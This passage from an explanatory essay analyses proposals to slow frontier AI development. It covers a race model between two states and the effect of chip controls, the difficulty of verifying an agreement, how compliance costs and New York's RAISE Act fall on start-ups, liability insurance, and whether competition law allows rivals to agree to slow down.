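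The criticism applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Audits and evaluators cost money, which a large company can spare more easily than a small one. A speed limit at the frontier holds back the leaders and lets followers catch up. It would protect incumbents only if it also stopped newcomers from reaching a level the leaders had already passed, or if the leaders used the agreement to avoid competing in other ways.

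### Slowing down while a rival abroad continues

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between Amodei's wish to slow down and his wish to stay ahead of China, and compares his plan with a result from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. That paper models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. Both pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. Sometimes each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. In the last case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

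A simplified example shows what chip controls could do in this last case. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Suppose also, as the paper does, that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. The follower has a 10 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 40 percent chance if it races alone. It will race unless it considers a catastrophe more than four times as bad as winning is good.

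Now suppose stricter controls cut those chances to zero and 10 percent. If racing costs nothing extra, the follower will still race unless it considers a catastrophe more than 5.7 times as bad. It is harder to persuade than before, because pausing now means certain defeat. But the risk of catastrophe falls from 6 to 1.5 percent, since the follower seldom wins. Controls may therefore make it safer for a leader to pause without giving the follower any reason to pause too. Convincing the follower that the danger is real could do both.

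The Chinese response has been hostile so far. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Compliance with a formal agreement would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express compares such an agreement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to let them in.

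### What rules cost newcomers

A safety rule that costs every company $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% from one with $50 million. Such a cost can determine whether anyone enters, even though it isn't an entry barrier in George Stigler's sense, since incumbents pay it too.

In the earlier example of a leader choosing its output, an entry cost of 25 was too low for deterrence to pay, so the leader shared the market. If a new rule raises the cost to 50, the leader does better by producing about 76 units and keeping the entrant out. This is true even if the leader pays for compliance too, because it pays the same amount either way. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from about 5,560 to 10,000. (Customers in this example actually pay less, about 24 instead of 32.5, because the leader has to produce so much to deter entry. They lose this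 benefit if the rule alone is enough to keep newcomers away.)

Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting them from safety rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that these companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A start-up can therefore enter and grow for some time before these duties apply to it.

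Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Open-weight models earn little relative to how widely people use them, so a revenue threshold could miss the developer of a very widely used model. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover that developer, but every developer near the threshold would have to pay for tests. The law's fines are also small, so it relies more on publicity than on punishment. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue.

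A waiting period before release treats large and small developers more equally. If everyone has to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, developers stay in the same order and the lags in months don't change. If only American developers had to wait, the delay could eliminate most or all of a short public lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, trailed by 64 days at its release. But the leaders would still have the better models internally, and followers would have to wait longer to distil them.

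Liability, unlike compliance costs, falls hardest on large companies. A small company couldn't pay for a disaster, so it has less reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance would make a start-up face the full cost. But if its product carried a 1 percent risk of causing $1 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $10 million. That is a fifth of the value of a $50 million start-up, and many such companies would never enter the market.

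Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that competitors rush less when there are fewer of them. If they are right, keeping some out could make the rest safer. A regulator that kept competitors out for this reason would be deliberately accepting more concentration, and would need to be sure that the remaining rivals did not race each other harder.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. In his essay, he asks for a waiver from competition law so that companies can agree on limits, according to The New Indian Express. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could easily violate that rule.

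A concern for safety may not be a defence for restricting competition. An engineers' association barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of rivals that agree to hold technology back. In 1969 the American government accused the country's main car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

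An agreement to slow AI could raise profits even if the technology were harmless, because firms could spend less on getting ahead. So an outsider can't tell from the agreement alone whether the firms want safety or less competition.

Companies have several ways to slow down without a private agreement. Each can delay its own models, as Anthropic did in November. They can lobby together for a law that binds everyone, which American competition law generally allows. They can probably share some safety information, since the American authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats. Only an agreement about speed clearly needs a waiver from competition law. A narrow waiver could cover tests and waiting periods for the most capable models, with a public authority checking that the companies did not also agree on prices or on which newcomers to supply.
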